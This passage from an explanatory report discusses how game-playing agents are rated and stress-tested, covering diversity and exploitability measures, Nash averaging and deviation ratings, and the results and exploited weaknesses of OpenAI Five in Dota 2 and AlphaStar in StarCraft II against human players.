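The group with the highest diversity also had the highest win rate, but it was only three points higher than that of the group with no diversity. The circle had moderate diversity and did worst by a wide margin. Garnelo and colleagues conclude that diversity alone did not lead to better performance in StarCraft. They also report that the method meant to increase effective diversity collapsed onto a single agent in that game.

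However, the study measured diversity by results in the simple games, using effective diversity, and by behaviour in StarCraft. The StarCraft score compares each pair of agents on the unit type where they differ most, and squares the difference in how often they build it. The group's score is the lowest of these values. A score of 39% means that even the two most similar agents differed by about 62 percentage points in how often they built some unit type. One matching pair is enough to make the score zero, so the group that trained alone may still have contained quite different agents. The StarCraft results are good evidence that building different units does not make a group stronger, but they provide little evidence about diversity of results.

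The table uses average win rates because every group had an RPP of exactly zero against the full set of test opponents. Each set of results therefore included at least one test strategy that none of the four agents ever beat. Even groups that won nearly half their games on average had this weakness, much as league A was nearly helpless against B3.

### How much weakness can a population expose?

A varied population can also serve as a pool of ready-made attackers. Lanctot and colleagues define the within-population exploitability of a strategy *π* as its worst average loss to any member of the population *Q*:

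$$\text{expl}_Q(\pi) = \max_{b \in Q} u(b, \pi)$$

This measure replaces the search for the best possible counter-strategy with a simple check of the existing results. The figure of about 75% for the 43 bots compares it with the bots' losses to newly trained attackers. The researchers trained eight attackers per bot, using two learning algorithms with four memory lengths each for past moves, and kept the most successful attacker.

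On average, a bot lost 316 points per game to the opponent in the population that beat it by the most and 420 to its best trained attacker, a ratio of 75.2%. For most bots, the ratio was between 50% and 100%. The true ratio may be lower, because a stronger attacker might have won more than 420 points. Noise has the opposite effect, because taking the largest of many noisy results exaggerates the loss. For example, the bot that plays completely at random cannot lose on average, yet its measured exploitability was 1.2 points.

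Lanctot and colleagues judged 75.2% close enough to use the less computationally demanding measure for the rest of their work. They acknowledge that the fit depends on having bots that can exploit the mistakes in question. It also becomes less meaningful once an agent has trained against those same bots. Their best learning agent trained against the whole population and a copy of itself, and it lost by at most 11 points to any of the 43 bots. This shows it had learned to handle those opponents, but an attacker trained specifically against it might have beaten it by much more.

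Similarly, AlphaStar's main agents repeatedly played the league opponents that were hardest for them to beat, so they were trained directly to improve their worst result within the league.

### Ratings that ignore copies

Leagues are full of near-duplicates, and duplicates can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the league in the four-checkpoint example had saved v1 five times. Nothing about the play has changed, but the mean win rates against the other players have:

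| | Mean win rate, one v1 | Mean win rate, five copies of v1 | Nash average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 47% | 49% | 0 |
| v2 | 37% | 56% | −2.5 |
| v3 | 52% | 54% | 0 |
| v4 | 65% | 48% | 0 |

The best checkpoint becomes the worst and the worst becomes the best, because v2 beats v1 and v4 loses to it.

The last column uses Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. An agent's Nash average is its expected result against the population's Nash mixture, shown here in percentage points above or below an even score. If there are several Nash mixtures, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. The five copies of v1 therefore share the 50% that a single v1 would have had, and every rating stays the same. This lets developers include all their agents without first deciding which are redundant.

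Balduzzi and colleagues also extended Elo by giving each player two extra numbers, which capture cycles with the same formula as the disc game. They tried it on seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program called Zen. One AlphaGo version beat another 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings, while the extended version got all three right. A closer fit was to be expected, because the extended version used three numbers per player to fit only 28 pairings among the eight programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that copies of a player can still distort these ratings.

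The same paper criticises Nash averaging for discarding too much data. When researchers use it to compare agents across many tasks, the Nash mixture may contain only a few tasks, so most of the data has no influence on the ratings. Nash averaging also ignores duplicate tasks, so an evaluator can't make a task count for more by including it several times. A developer may want that kind of control in a league too, for example to give more weight to an opening that most human opponents favour.

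Nash averaging works only for two sides with opposite interests. With more players, or with partly shared interests, a game can have many separate Nash equilibria that give different ratings, and finding them is hard. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, use a looser kind of equilibrium that avoids this. Imagine a coordinator who draws a complete line-up at random, with one strategy for each player. The line-ups are in equilibrium if no player could gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and always playing some fixed strategy. The rating of a strategy *a′* for player *k* is the gain from doing exactly that:

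$$r_k(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,\big[\,G_k(a', a_{-k}) - G_k(a)\,\big]$$

Here *σ*(*a*) is the probability of line-up *a*, *G<sub>k</sub>* is player *k*'s payoff, and *a<sub>−k</sub>* is what the others play. In equilibrium no gain is positive, so the best possible rating is zero. To choose among equilibria, the method makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach this limit, and repeats this for the rest. Copying a strategy only repeats a constraint, so the ratings don't change.

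Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same choice. Simple averaging gave rock the highest rating when the population contained an even spread of mixed strategies, but scissors the highest when most of the strategies were close to paper. Deviation ratings were equal for all strategies in both cases.

They also rated language models on 18 tasks from the benchmark LiveBench, using data from August 2024. Two players each chose a model, and a third was rewarded for choosing a task that separated the two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place because each was particularly good at one of the tasks.

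Deviation ratings add little to Nash averaging for StarCraft between two players or Dota 2 between two teams. Marris and colleagues prove that in such games the two methods give the same ratings apart from a constant. Neither would measure progress well over a single training run, because any agent that beats all its predecessors gets the top rating, however much it improved.

The guarantee about copies also covers only agents whose results are identical to another agent's or an exact blend of other agents' results. Neighbouring checkpoints differ slightly, and small differences can change the ratings a great deal. If v4 beats v1 in 51% of games, v4 makes up the whole mixture, and v2's Nash average is −40 because v4 beats it 90% of the time, but if v4 beats v1 in 49% of games, v2 ties for first place.

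## What did people find when they played OpenAI Five?

The ratings and matrices described so far depend mostly on opponents from training. People bring strategies developed outside training, and OpenAI saw in 2017 how much this mattered for its one-on-one Dota 2 bot.

### The bot that visitors beat

Between 7 and 11 August 2017, six current or former professionals played the newest version of the bot, which won 26 games and lost one. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published on 11 August, described the bot as undefeated against many top professionals, including SumaiL and Arteezy. According to the record OpenAI gave five days later, SumaiL won two of three games against the 9 August version but lost 6–0 to the 10 August version, which he called unbeatable. The bot beat Arteezy 10–0 on 9 August.

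A current version of the bot lost only once, when Pajkatt bought a health-restoring magic wand unusually early, baited the bot into a fight and then healed. The bot was usually good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand, because OpenAI had limited its bots to a few dozen sets of items. OpenAI added Pajkatt's choice to the list and kept training.

Self-play could also produce habits aimed at other bots. Two days after Pajkatt's win, a new version began losing a lot of health at the start of its games because it had learned to bait other bots into attacking it. OpenAI used the older version for the opening of each game until more self-play fixed the problem by teaching the bots to counter the trick.

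OpenAI also set up the bot at The International, Dota 2's annual world championship, where visitors could try to beat it by any means. They played over 1,000 games, and three kinds of attack worked:

- Creep pulling. Creeps are weak units that walk along fixed paths and fight whatever they meet. A player could catch them just as they appeared near the bot's towers and make them give chase. After several rounds, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
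- Extra speed. Two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, gave the player a big speed advantage at the start and allowed a quick kill. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot once more.
- Early damage. Several players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five area attacks, called razes, in quick succession. This took a lot of skill, and these players had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 MMR.

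The professionals were at least as skilled as the visitors, but each played only a few games and probably played much as they would against a person. The visitors may also have had an easier opponent, since they faced an older version of the bot (Irpan, 2019, *OpenAI Finals*).

OpenAI thought it could fix each exploit as it had fixed the wand problem, but it wrote that the five-player system would have to handle strange situations it had never encountered.

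### From amateurs to the world champions

OpenAI Five began to beat amateur teams in mid-2018. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* also lists early wins over a team of Valve employees and a semi-professional team. Berner and colleagues give the major matches, with game lengths rounded here to the nearest minute:

| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five | Minutes per game | Choice of heroes |
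|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | An internal team and an audience team | Won 4 | 15, 21, 32, 24 | Same heroes on both sides |
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four of them with professional experience | Won 2, lost 1 | 22, 25, 36 | Teams chose in turn; the audience chose for OpenAI Five in the loss |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Won 1, lost 2 | 17, 49, 39 | Teams chose in turn |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | Lost 2 | 52, 46 | Set by a third party |
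| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Won 3 | 49, 48, 32 | Set line-ups twice, then teams chose |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Won every game | About 25 each | Varied |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Won 3 | 17, 32, 28 | Teams chose in turn, with the order reversed in the last game |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2 | 38, 21 | Teams chose in turn |

The loss on 5 August, at an event OpenAI called the Benchmark, is poor evidence of a hidden weakness, because the agent had predicted it. One of the network's outputs estimated its chance of winning. To choose heroes, OpenAI computed this estimate for the opening moment of each of 11 million possible match-ups and searched for the best line-up. Before the two games that OpenAI Five won, the estimates were 95% and 76%, although human observers thought the first match-up looked about even.

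For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* describes the line-up as deliberately bad and consisting entirely of "cores", heroes who need a lot of gold to become strong. OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9%. It rose to 17% at one point, but the human team won.

Team Secret's two wins four days later are more informative, since OpenAI Five had chosen its own heroes. Every game that OpenAI Five lost in August 2018, including these two, lasted longer than any game it had won up to then. Its longest win had taken 31 minutes and 33 seconds, and its shortest loss took 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

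Berner and colleagues report that early in training, OpenAI Five put large group fights ahead of gathering resources. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but it had no way to recover from falling behind, and its losses often took more than 45 minutes.

OpenAI reported that its agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games it lost at The International. Against paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, it regained some ground in the middle of the game and then lost to a series of strategic attacks.

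The extra couriers in earlier games had constantly brought healing items, which let the heroes keep attacking when they would normally have gone home to recover. But OpenAI did not blame the losses on the switch to a single courier. It thought the agent needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its last hand-written parts. After the Benchmark, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quoted an opinion that nobody could beat the bots on mechanical skill, so a team would have to use items, abilities and the hidden parts of the map in unexpected ways.

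The games against Team Lithium in October were the closest to a repeat of the August test. Two of them used set line-ups from The International on the same version of the game, and OpenAI Five won both, each in more than 48 minutes. Lithium was a different opponent, but the wins are good evidence that further training had at least partly fixed the weakness in long games. Later games were rarely long enough to test this again. SG Esports surrendered four games, each in under 28 minutes, and Alliance's longest game lasted less than 32 minutes.

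### Two games against OG

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG's line-up for the first game of their April 2019 match targeted OpenAI Five's supposed weakness to early ambushes and unpredictable play. Topson, an OG player, used Riki, a hero who can become invisible. OG still lost that game in 38 minutes and lost the next in 21.

Observers disagreed about what this proved. On Reddit that day, gwern thought the first game was even until about the middle and the other was a rout. OpenAI Five had never fallen behind, so gwern could not tell whether it had learned to play long games or was just so strong early in a game that no opponent could make it last. Another commenter wrote that teams usually counter a group attack by split-pushing, in which fast-moving heroes avoid the group and destroy undefended buildings elsewhere. The heroes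 best suited to this were not among the 17 in use.

OG's captain, N0tail, thought his team could learn to beat OpenAI Five. In an interview that Irpan quotes, he said OG would surely win one game out of five, would win more often over ten, and would be winning "very very reliably" over fifty. He later pointed to flaws in how OpenAI Five handled vision, meaning which parts of the map a team can see.

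That forecast depends on human teams adapting faster than OpenAI Five. In a tweet quoted by Packt Hub (2019), OpenAI's Greg Brockman compared OpenAI Five to an insect whose instincts cope with many unexpected things but which can't quickly learn new skills. A human team could change its approach after every game, but had little time to do so in a best-of-three match.

### Opening the agent to everyone

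OpenAI announced at the match that anyone could soon play the agent online. The event, OpenAI Five Arena, ran for 78 hours, from the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April. OpenAI said beforehand that it wanted to learn how exploitable OpenAI Five was and whether people could reliably beat it. Berner and colleagues write that beating the champions shows very high skill but doesn't show that an agent can handle everything the human community might try.

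Irpan predicted that somebody would find an odd strategy the agent could not handle. He reasoned that far more people would be trying than in any staged match, and that the number of attempts would matter more than the players' skill.

The agent did not learn from the Arena's games. In a Reddit discussion opened by nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, the developers explained that they had exported a frozen copy a few days before the event. As WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, every team met the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. The Arena therefore allowed the repeated attempts that N0tail had wanted, and players also shared ideas on Reddit and Discord.

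OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 games (99.4%) and lost 42, to 29 different teams.

However, people abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as OpenAI Five's wins, some right after choosing heroes. Without these games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. The share of games that people won nearly doubles, from 0.58% to 1.02%.

The true win rate probably lies between the two figures. Most people who quit were probably losing, so excluding their games makes the agent look slightly worse than it was. Counting all those games as wins assumes that none of these teams would have come back, or won a game they left at the start. GamesBeat combines the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which belongs to the larger total that includes abandoned games.

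The 99.4% is also a share of games, although Berner and colleagues write at one point that OpenAI Five defeated 99.4% of human players. The 29 teams that beat it were 0.9% of all teams. GamesBeat reports 115 winning players, and WIN.gg reports that 15,019 people entered competitive games, so about 0.8% of them won at least once. Twenty-nine full teams of five would have 145 places, so some players probably won with more than one team.

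### One team won ten in a row

The agent first lost after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winner as Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, which won in 45 minutes amid allegations that the human side had cheated.

Another team later won ten games in a row. If the team had only the average 1% human chance of winning each game, the probability of ten straight wins would have been about one in 10<sup>20</sup>. Even a team that won half its games against OpenAI Five would win all of a given ten games only once in 1,024 tries. A team would need to win about 74% of its games to have a 5% chance of doing so. This team had almost certainly found a way to win most of the time, at least while the streak lasted.

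The team's ten wins were nearly a quarter of all the agent's losses. The other 28 winning teams shared at most 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Press accounts of the other streaks conflict. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three straight games, but that would require at least 44 losses, and the agent had at most 42.

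ONE Esports reports that the team with ten wins refused to fight OpenAI Five as a group and split-pushed instead, with its players spreading out along the three lanes that lead to the enemy base. They also cut creeps, killing or stopping OpenAI Five's creeps before they could reach the human base. In Dota 2, buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes could reach the base and still struggle to destroy it.

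The human players used invisibility to attack a building and escape before OpenAI Five's heroes could catch them. They also bought items that increase damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the ancient, the structure a team must destroy to win, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it, and the players could destroy it quickly.

Invisibility was evidently not enough by itself, since OG had used an invisible hero and lost. The combination seems to have worked by keeping the game away from the large fights where the agent was strongest. It resembles the split-pushing that the Reddit commenter had recommended, but without the heroes the commenter thought it needed. Visitors in 2017 had done something similar when they pulled creeps away from where the bot needed them.

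OpenAI's internal tests were unlikely to reveal this weakness, because the agent had relied on group fights from the start and few of its earlier versions would have avoided them for a whole game.

### Weaknesses that more self-play could not remove

During the Arena, a commenter in nadipity's discussion noted that OpenAI Five could not see where certain spells had landed. One was Shrapnel, which damages everyone in an area. The agent's heroes would walk into it, lose some health and walk out again. Another was Fissure, which raises a temporary barrier. The heroes could detect the barrier only when they tried to move and took an unexpected route. A developer posting as suchenzang agreed and said the team had inevitably missed some of the information available in the game.

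More training could not have taught the agent to detect these spells directly. Comparing it with its own past versions would not have revealed this handicap, because they lacked the same input.

Another known problem was the bots' use of wards, which players place to reveal parts of the map. Someone in the discussion asked why the bots sometimes put four in the same spot. OpenAI's best guess was that they were clearing space for more valuable items, since hand-written rules bought the wards and the agent could end up carrying some it had no use for. A developer posting as FakePsyho was fairly sure that the agent had placed wards much better at the Benchmark eight months earlier, though the team gave no measurements. If he was right, the agent had lost part of a skill while its rating kept rising.

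FakePsyho also reported that OpenAI Five greatly underestimated how well an attack by all five heroes would work against people, because it had only ever played itself and people defend against such attacks less well than bots do. Self-play can thus make an agent too cautious against people as well as too trusting.

Brockman, quoted by ONE Esports, called the hand-written parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but said the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility. OpenAI had no plans to keep building a stronger competitor, so it did not test whether OpenAI Five would have learned to stop the ten-win team with more self-play.

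### Had anyone found an easy exploit?

After the Arena, Brockman told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness but nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots with hand-written rules. The evidence largely supports this, since a trick that anyone could copy would have produced winners at all levels. The 115 winning players had an average solo rating of 6,500 MMR, and 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank.

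A reliable way to win would also have spread among players. WIN.gg reports that only three teams had beaten the agent in the first 1,000 games. The other 26 winning teams came from the remaining 6,257 games, or about four per 1,000. With numbers this small, the difference is hardly an increase, even though players had been sharing what they learned for three days. The mix of teams may have changed over the weekend, which could hide some improvement, but nothing suggests that winning suddenly became easy.

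Brockman's statement doesn't fully answer whether people could reliably beat OpenAI Five, which the Arena was meant to find out, because an exploit can be hard to carry out and still work nearly every time. The ten-game streak shows that at least one team could do it. The plan needed five coordinated players who could each survive alone on the map, which probably explains why so few others managed it. The world champions had lost every game under similar rules about a week earlier, so nobody could have inferred from that match that such a plan existed.

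### Why 99.4% says little about the worst case

Let *n<sub>t</sub>* be the number of games that team *t* played and *w<sub>t</sub>* its chance of winning each one. The Arena's overall result estimates the average on the left, while exploitability concerns the maximum on the right:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{\sum_t n_t w_t}{\sum_t n_t} \qquad\qquad w_{\max} = \max_t w_t$$

OpenAI Five's average win rate weights each team by how many games it played. One team's ten wins in a row were the most damaging evidence from the event, but they made up only 0.14% of the games. Without that team, the win rate would have been about 99.6% instead of 99.4%, even though OpenAI Five would have had the same weakness.

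The average win rate also depends on who plays. Another 7,000 games against beginners would have raised it to about 99.7%, even if the agent had not changed. OpenAI could not correct for this by breaking the win rate down by skill level. When someone asked for those figures during the Arena, FakePsyho replied that the team had only the public data.

Even the best result by any team that took part is only a lower bound on what a determined opponent could achieve. Most teams barely searched for a weakness. They played an average of 2.3 games each, fewer than the five N0tail had expected OG to need for its first win.

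The teams that won at least once seem to have been more persistent than the others. GamesBeat reports that they won 24% of their games. If this figure pools all their games, the 29 teams played about 175 in total, or six each. The 24% overstates their strength because it excludes equally good teams that were unlucky, and teams that played more often had more chances to be included. But it is more than forty times the 0.58% that people won overall, and the team with ten wins had a win rate well above 24%.

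## How well did AlphaStar do against people?

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against two professionals, who each played five games and faced a different agent in every game. This was a more cautious test than OpenAI's, in which thousands of teams could play one frozen agent as often as they liked.

### Ten wins in December 2018

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss because the agents had trained only on Protoss against Protoss, and prepared with about a hundred games. According to Synced (2019), TLO considered that Protoss play "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of all players. DeepMind rated it higher, at Grandmaster level, the top tier of the public ladder, which is limited to 200 players in each region.

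A week later, after more training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. This result is more impressive because MaNa specialises in Protoss and was, according to DeepMind, among the ten strongest Protoss players. All ten games took place on one map, Catalyst. The agents were also faster than the human players and could see more of the map at once, and critics attributed the wins to these advantages.

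DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, in which MaNa played one more game. MaNa won, so the professionals finished with one win in eleven games, as Newcomb (2019) reported in *Have Hope, Humanity*.

AlphaStar's 5–0 score against MaNa shows that it could beat a top professional, but five games are too few to measure how much stronger it was. A player who wins 45% of games against an opponent will lose all five games of a match about one time in twenty. The score therefore makes it unlikely that MaNa was the stronger player under those conditions, but the two could still have been fairly close in strength.

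### A new opponent every game

DeepMind drew the agents from the league's Nash mixture without replacement, so nobody met the same agent twice. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts counts eleven different agents across the eleven games (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). The agents' styles differed, partly because some had received extra rewards during training for building particular units.

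In an ordinary five-game match, a player who loses the first game has learned something about the opponent. Suppose every agent has one fatal flaw, and a good player needs one game to find it. The player would lose the first game against a single agent and win the next four, but would lose all five games against five agents with different flaws, even though each agent is just as easy to exploit.

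What a player learned about one agent's habits could help in the next game only if the next agent shared them. MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept an economy strong enough to keep playing. A human opponent who built so many military buildings early would usually be trying to win at once. MaNa prepared for that by defending too heavily and neglecting the economy, and did not notice AlphaStar's pattern during the five games. MaNa thought AlphaStar's biggest advantage was that its opponent knew so little about it.

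Changing agents between games was legitimate. Human professionals also vary their play to be unpredictable, which is the purpose of a Nash mixture. Drawing agents without replacement does strictly depart from the mixture. In a league of rock, paper and scissors, a player who had already met rock and paper would know that scissors came next. This made no practical difference against MaNa, who had no way to identify the agents. But five different agents produced the 5–0 score, so it is little evidence of how any one of them would have done over five games.

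### MaNa's win in January

For the live game, DeepMind used a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. It had trained for seven days.

The prototype started better, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players*. It sent Oracles, fast flying units that are good at killing workers, into MaNa's base. In the December games, AlphaStar's agents had built more workers than professionals thought useful. MaNa had prepared by copying this, which made the losses easier to absorb.

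MaNa then loaded Immortals, which are heavy ground units, into a flying transport called a Warp Prism and threatened AlphaStar's base with them. AlphaStar turned its whole army back to defend, the transport withdrew, and when the army set off again, MaNa repeated the threat. AlphaStar never found a better response. It kept building Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units, although a single Phoenix, which can, might have chased the transport away. Meanwhile, MaNa built a stronger army with better weapons, and eventually attacked and won.

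MaNa also thought the agents were stubborn about technology. They had won so often with basic units that they built little else, and that was no longer enough in the live game.

### Why did the prototype lose?

Korzekwa considers three explanations: the agent couldn't handle the camera, it had trained for too little time, or AlphaStar had always had flaws like this and MaNa was only now able to find one.

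The camera restriction is a plausible explanation because it was the most obvious change. An agent that sees one part of the map at a time has to remember what is happening elsewhere, and Korzekwa observed that the prototype seemed less willing than the December agents to split its forces. However, DeepMind reported that its camera agent was almost as strong as a new agent without the restriction, and that it exceeded 7,000 MMR on an internal leaderboard. If that rating was accurate, the restriction weakened the agent only slightly against other agents. It may still have made the agent more vulnerable to this trick.

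Korzekwa supports the short-training explanation by pointing out that the prototype had trained for about as long as the agents that played TLO. In the league's internal games, those agents lost 94% of the time to the later ones that played MaNa, a large difference for one week of training. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind trained the prototype against the existing league, so it faced strong opponents from the start, while the agents that played TLO came from a league that was still developing. The prototype may therefore have improved more in seven days than they did.

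Korzekwa favours these two explanations but finds the third hard to dismiss. The day after the broadcast, TLO said the agents the two players had faced often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid, and didn't fully respect chokepoints, the narrow passages where an army can get trapped. If TLO meant the December games as well as the live one, the flaw was older than the prototype. Later agents, which had trained for much longer and always with a camera, made similar mistakes on the public ladder.

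The old flaw therefore looks like a more likely explanation than it did in January 2019, though all the explanations can be partly true. David Silver, who co-led the project, said that MaNa seemed to have found a weakness but that it was hard to tell where it came from. Having MaNa try the same raids against the December agents would have tested this directly, but DeepMind reported no such games.

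The camera agent had a very high internal rating despite this weakness, perhaps because few opponents in the league tried such raids or did them well.

### Grandmaster on the public ladder

DeepMind then trained the larger league, which covered all three races. In the summer of 2019, its agents played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had agreed to take part. The agents now used a camera view and had stricter limits on their actions. They played on four maps, and Battle.net matched them with opponents of roughly equal strength.

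Vinyals and colleagues tested the agents at three stages of training:

| Stage | Games per race | MMR | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games only | 30 | 3,699 on average | Above 84% |
| After 27 days in the league | 60 | Not given as a single figure | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835 | Above 99.8% |

About 90,000 players on the European server were active enough to have a rank, so agents rated above 99.8% of them were still below about 180 people. The 27-day result is probably too low, because DeepMind ended that test while the ratings were still rising.

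After learning by imitation, the agents already played better than most players on the ladder, but far below professional level. League training then added about 2,350 rating points on average, which is the best evidence that progress inside the league carried over to games against people.

The final agents won 61 of their 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The Protoss agent won 25 of its 30 games, while the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each. Although the agents were rated above 99.8% of players, they lost almost a third of their games against the strong opponents that Battle.net chose for them.

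### From 30 games to a rating

DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts, so it could not simply read off one account's rating. It calculated the ratings from Blizzard's model, which gives a player rated *r* the following chance of beating an opponent rated *r<sub>i</sub>*:

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r_i}{400\sqrt{2+u^2+u_i^2}}\right) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r_i}{568}\right)$$

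Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*, and *u* and *u<sub>i</sub>* measure how uncertain the two ratings are. DeepMind set both to 0.1, the lowest value Battle.net allows, which gives the 568. A player who leads by 568 points wins 84% of the time. An agent's rating is the value of *r* that makes its actual wins and losses most likely.

To see how much 30 games can establish, suppose an agent wins 18 of them, or 60%, against opponents who all have the same rating. Φ(0.253) is 0.6, so the agent's estimated lead is 0.253 × 568, or about 140 points.

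But an agent's true win rate can easily differ from its record over 30 games. With 18 wins, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 75%. The same formula converts those limits to ratings 110 points below the opponents and 390 points above them. This interval is 500 points wide, and it allows for the agent being slightly weaker than the people it played.

Applying this simplified calculation to all three agents gives approximate ranges:

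| Final agent | Wins in 30 games | Published rating | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 5,950 to 6,550 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 5,800 to 6,300 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 5,600 to 6,100 |

The real opponents had different ratings, so the exact ranges would differ somewhat. The Terran agent's range overlaps heavily with both of the others, so its place in the order is uncertain. Protoss was probably stronger than Zerg, but the 440-point gap between them is only a little over twice its standard error. The average of the three ratings, about 6,050, is more certain, with a margin of around 160 points either way. Results for particular pairings of races are much less certain, because 30 games include only about ten against each opposing race. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar won every game it played as Protoss against Terran, but caution that the data are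 limited.

DeepMind checked its method on TLO's 200 most recent games and got a rating of 6,334, compared with the average of 6,336 that Battle.net had reported. This agreement is unsurprising, because Battle.net updates a player's rating from the same games. It shows that DeepMind applied the model correctly, but not that 30 games are enough, partly because the check used almost seven times as many.

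In December 2018, AlphaStar won all five of its games against TLO, but TLO was playing a second-choice race against agents with looser limits. The formula gives the final Protoss agent about a 46% chance of beating a player with TLO's rating of 6,336, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%. Korzekwa, who had to estimate the agents' strength from games that players posted online, also concluded that they would not be favourites in a rematch.

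### Why was the January estimate so much higher?

The internal estimate of over 7,000 MMR for the January agent is at least 725 points above the best ladder result, which the final Protoss agent achieved. If both numbers were on the same scale, the January agent would beat the final Protoss agent about 90% of the time. The small number of ladder games can't explain the gap, since 7,000 is far outside the uncertainty range of the Protoss agent's rating.

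Part of the gap could reflect a real difference in strength, because the agents played under different conditions. The January agents specialised in one pairing of races on one map, while the later Protoss agent had to play against all three races on four maps, with stricter limits on its actions. Specialising evidently helped, since Oriol Vinyals, the project's other leader, said in January that when DeepMind accidentally ran its agents on other ladder maps, they played decently but below the level of the broadcast. The camera is a less convincing reason, because the January agent that used one also exceeded 7,000.

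The internal scale is another possible cause. DeepMind's post does not explain how it converted results between agents into Blizzard's ratings. An agent that has played almost no games against people can get a human-style rating only through comparisons with other agents, and as with OpenAI Five's 254 points, the rating differences along such a chain may not add up.

In DeepMind's January chart, agents that had only imitated people started at around 3,000, and further training appeared to add 4,000 points. On the ladder, the Protoss agent went from 3,607 after imitation to 6,275 at the end of training, a gain of about 2,700. We would expect a smaller gain on the ladder if beating related agents in the league exaggerates progress against people, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two projects used different agents and different versions of the game.

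Nobody can say how many of the missing points come from each cause, because DeepMind did not publish ladder ratings for the January agents or convert the final agents' internal ratings to MMR. The final paper reports internal Elo on a separate scale, with zero set at the level of the game's built-in Elite bot, and uses MMR only for games on Battle.net. This is sounder because it keeps readers from mistaking a score against other agents for a human rank.

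### Mistakes in the replays

Players who suspected that they had met AlphaStar posted recordings of their games during the summer. Korzekwa describes several mistakes in them that skilled people almost never make:

- The agent put up buildings that trapped its own units inside its base.
- It crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy unit.
- It kept to a plan that was plainly failing.

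As with MaNa's raids, an opponent who knows about any of these habits can provoke it or wait for it, and needn't be faster than the agent. The third mistake is the most serious, because an agent that doesn't change its plan during a game gives the opponent time to work out how to beat it. Raza Sekha, a professional known as RazerBlader, described a game in which AlphaStar lost to an army of only flying units. DeepMind's tests had already included air attacks, since some of its validation agents used early flying units.

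Other odd behavior probably did not hurt AlphaStar's results. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, beat an opponent that seems to have been AlphaStar. When it had clearly lost, the opponent lifted its buildings into the air, which Terran players can do, and flew workers into Lowko's base to fight. AlphaStar's main reward depended only on winning or losing, so once a loss was certain, its choice of moves made little difference to the reward.

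The recordings can't show how common the mistakes were, because players are more likely to post a strange game than a dull one and may sometimes have mistaken another opponent for AlphaStar. Korzekwa wrote before DeepMind published its results, so some of the games may come from the 27-day agents. But even those had trained for almost four times as long as the prototype that lost in January. The extra training made the agents much stronger but didn't remove this type of mistake.

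In a comment that DeepMind published with the final results, MaNa said the new limits on AlphaStar made the games compelling and that a professional could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

### Had DeepMind met its goal?

DeepMind said in October 2019 that it had met its benchmark for AlphaStar. Scientific American reports that the company considered the StarCraft II challenge complete, although AlphaStar, unlike the programs for chess and Go, could not beat the world's best player.

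Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar the strongest program for any StarCraft game so far, but said it was not close to world-champion level and remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

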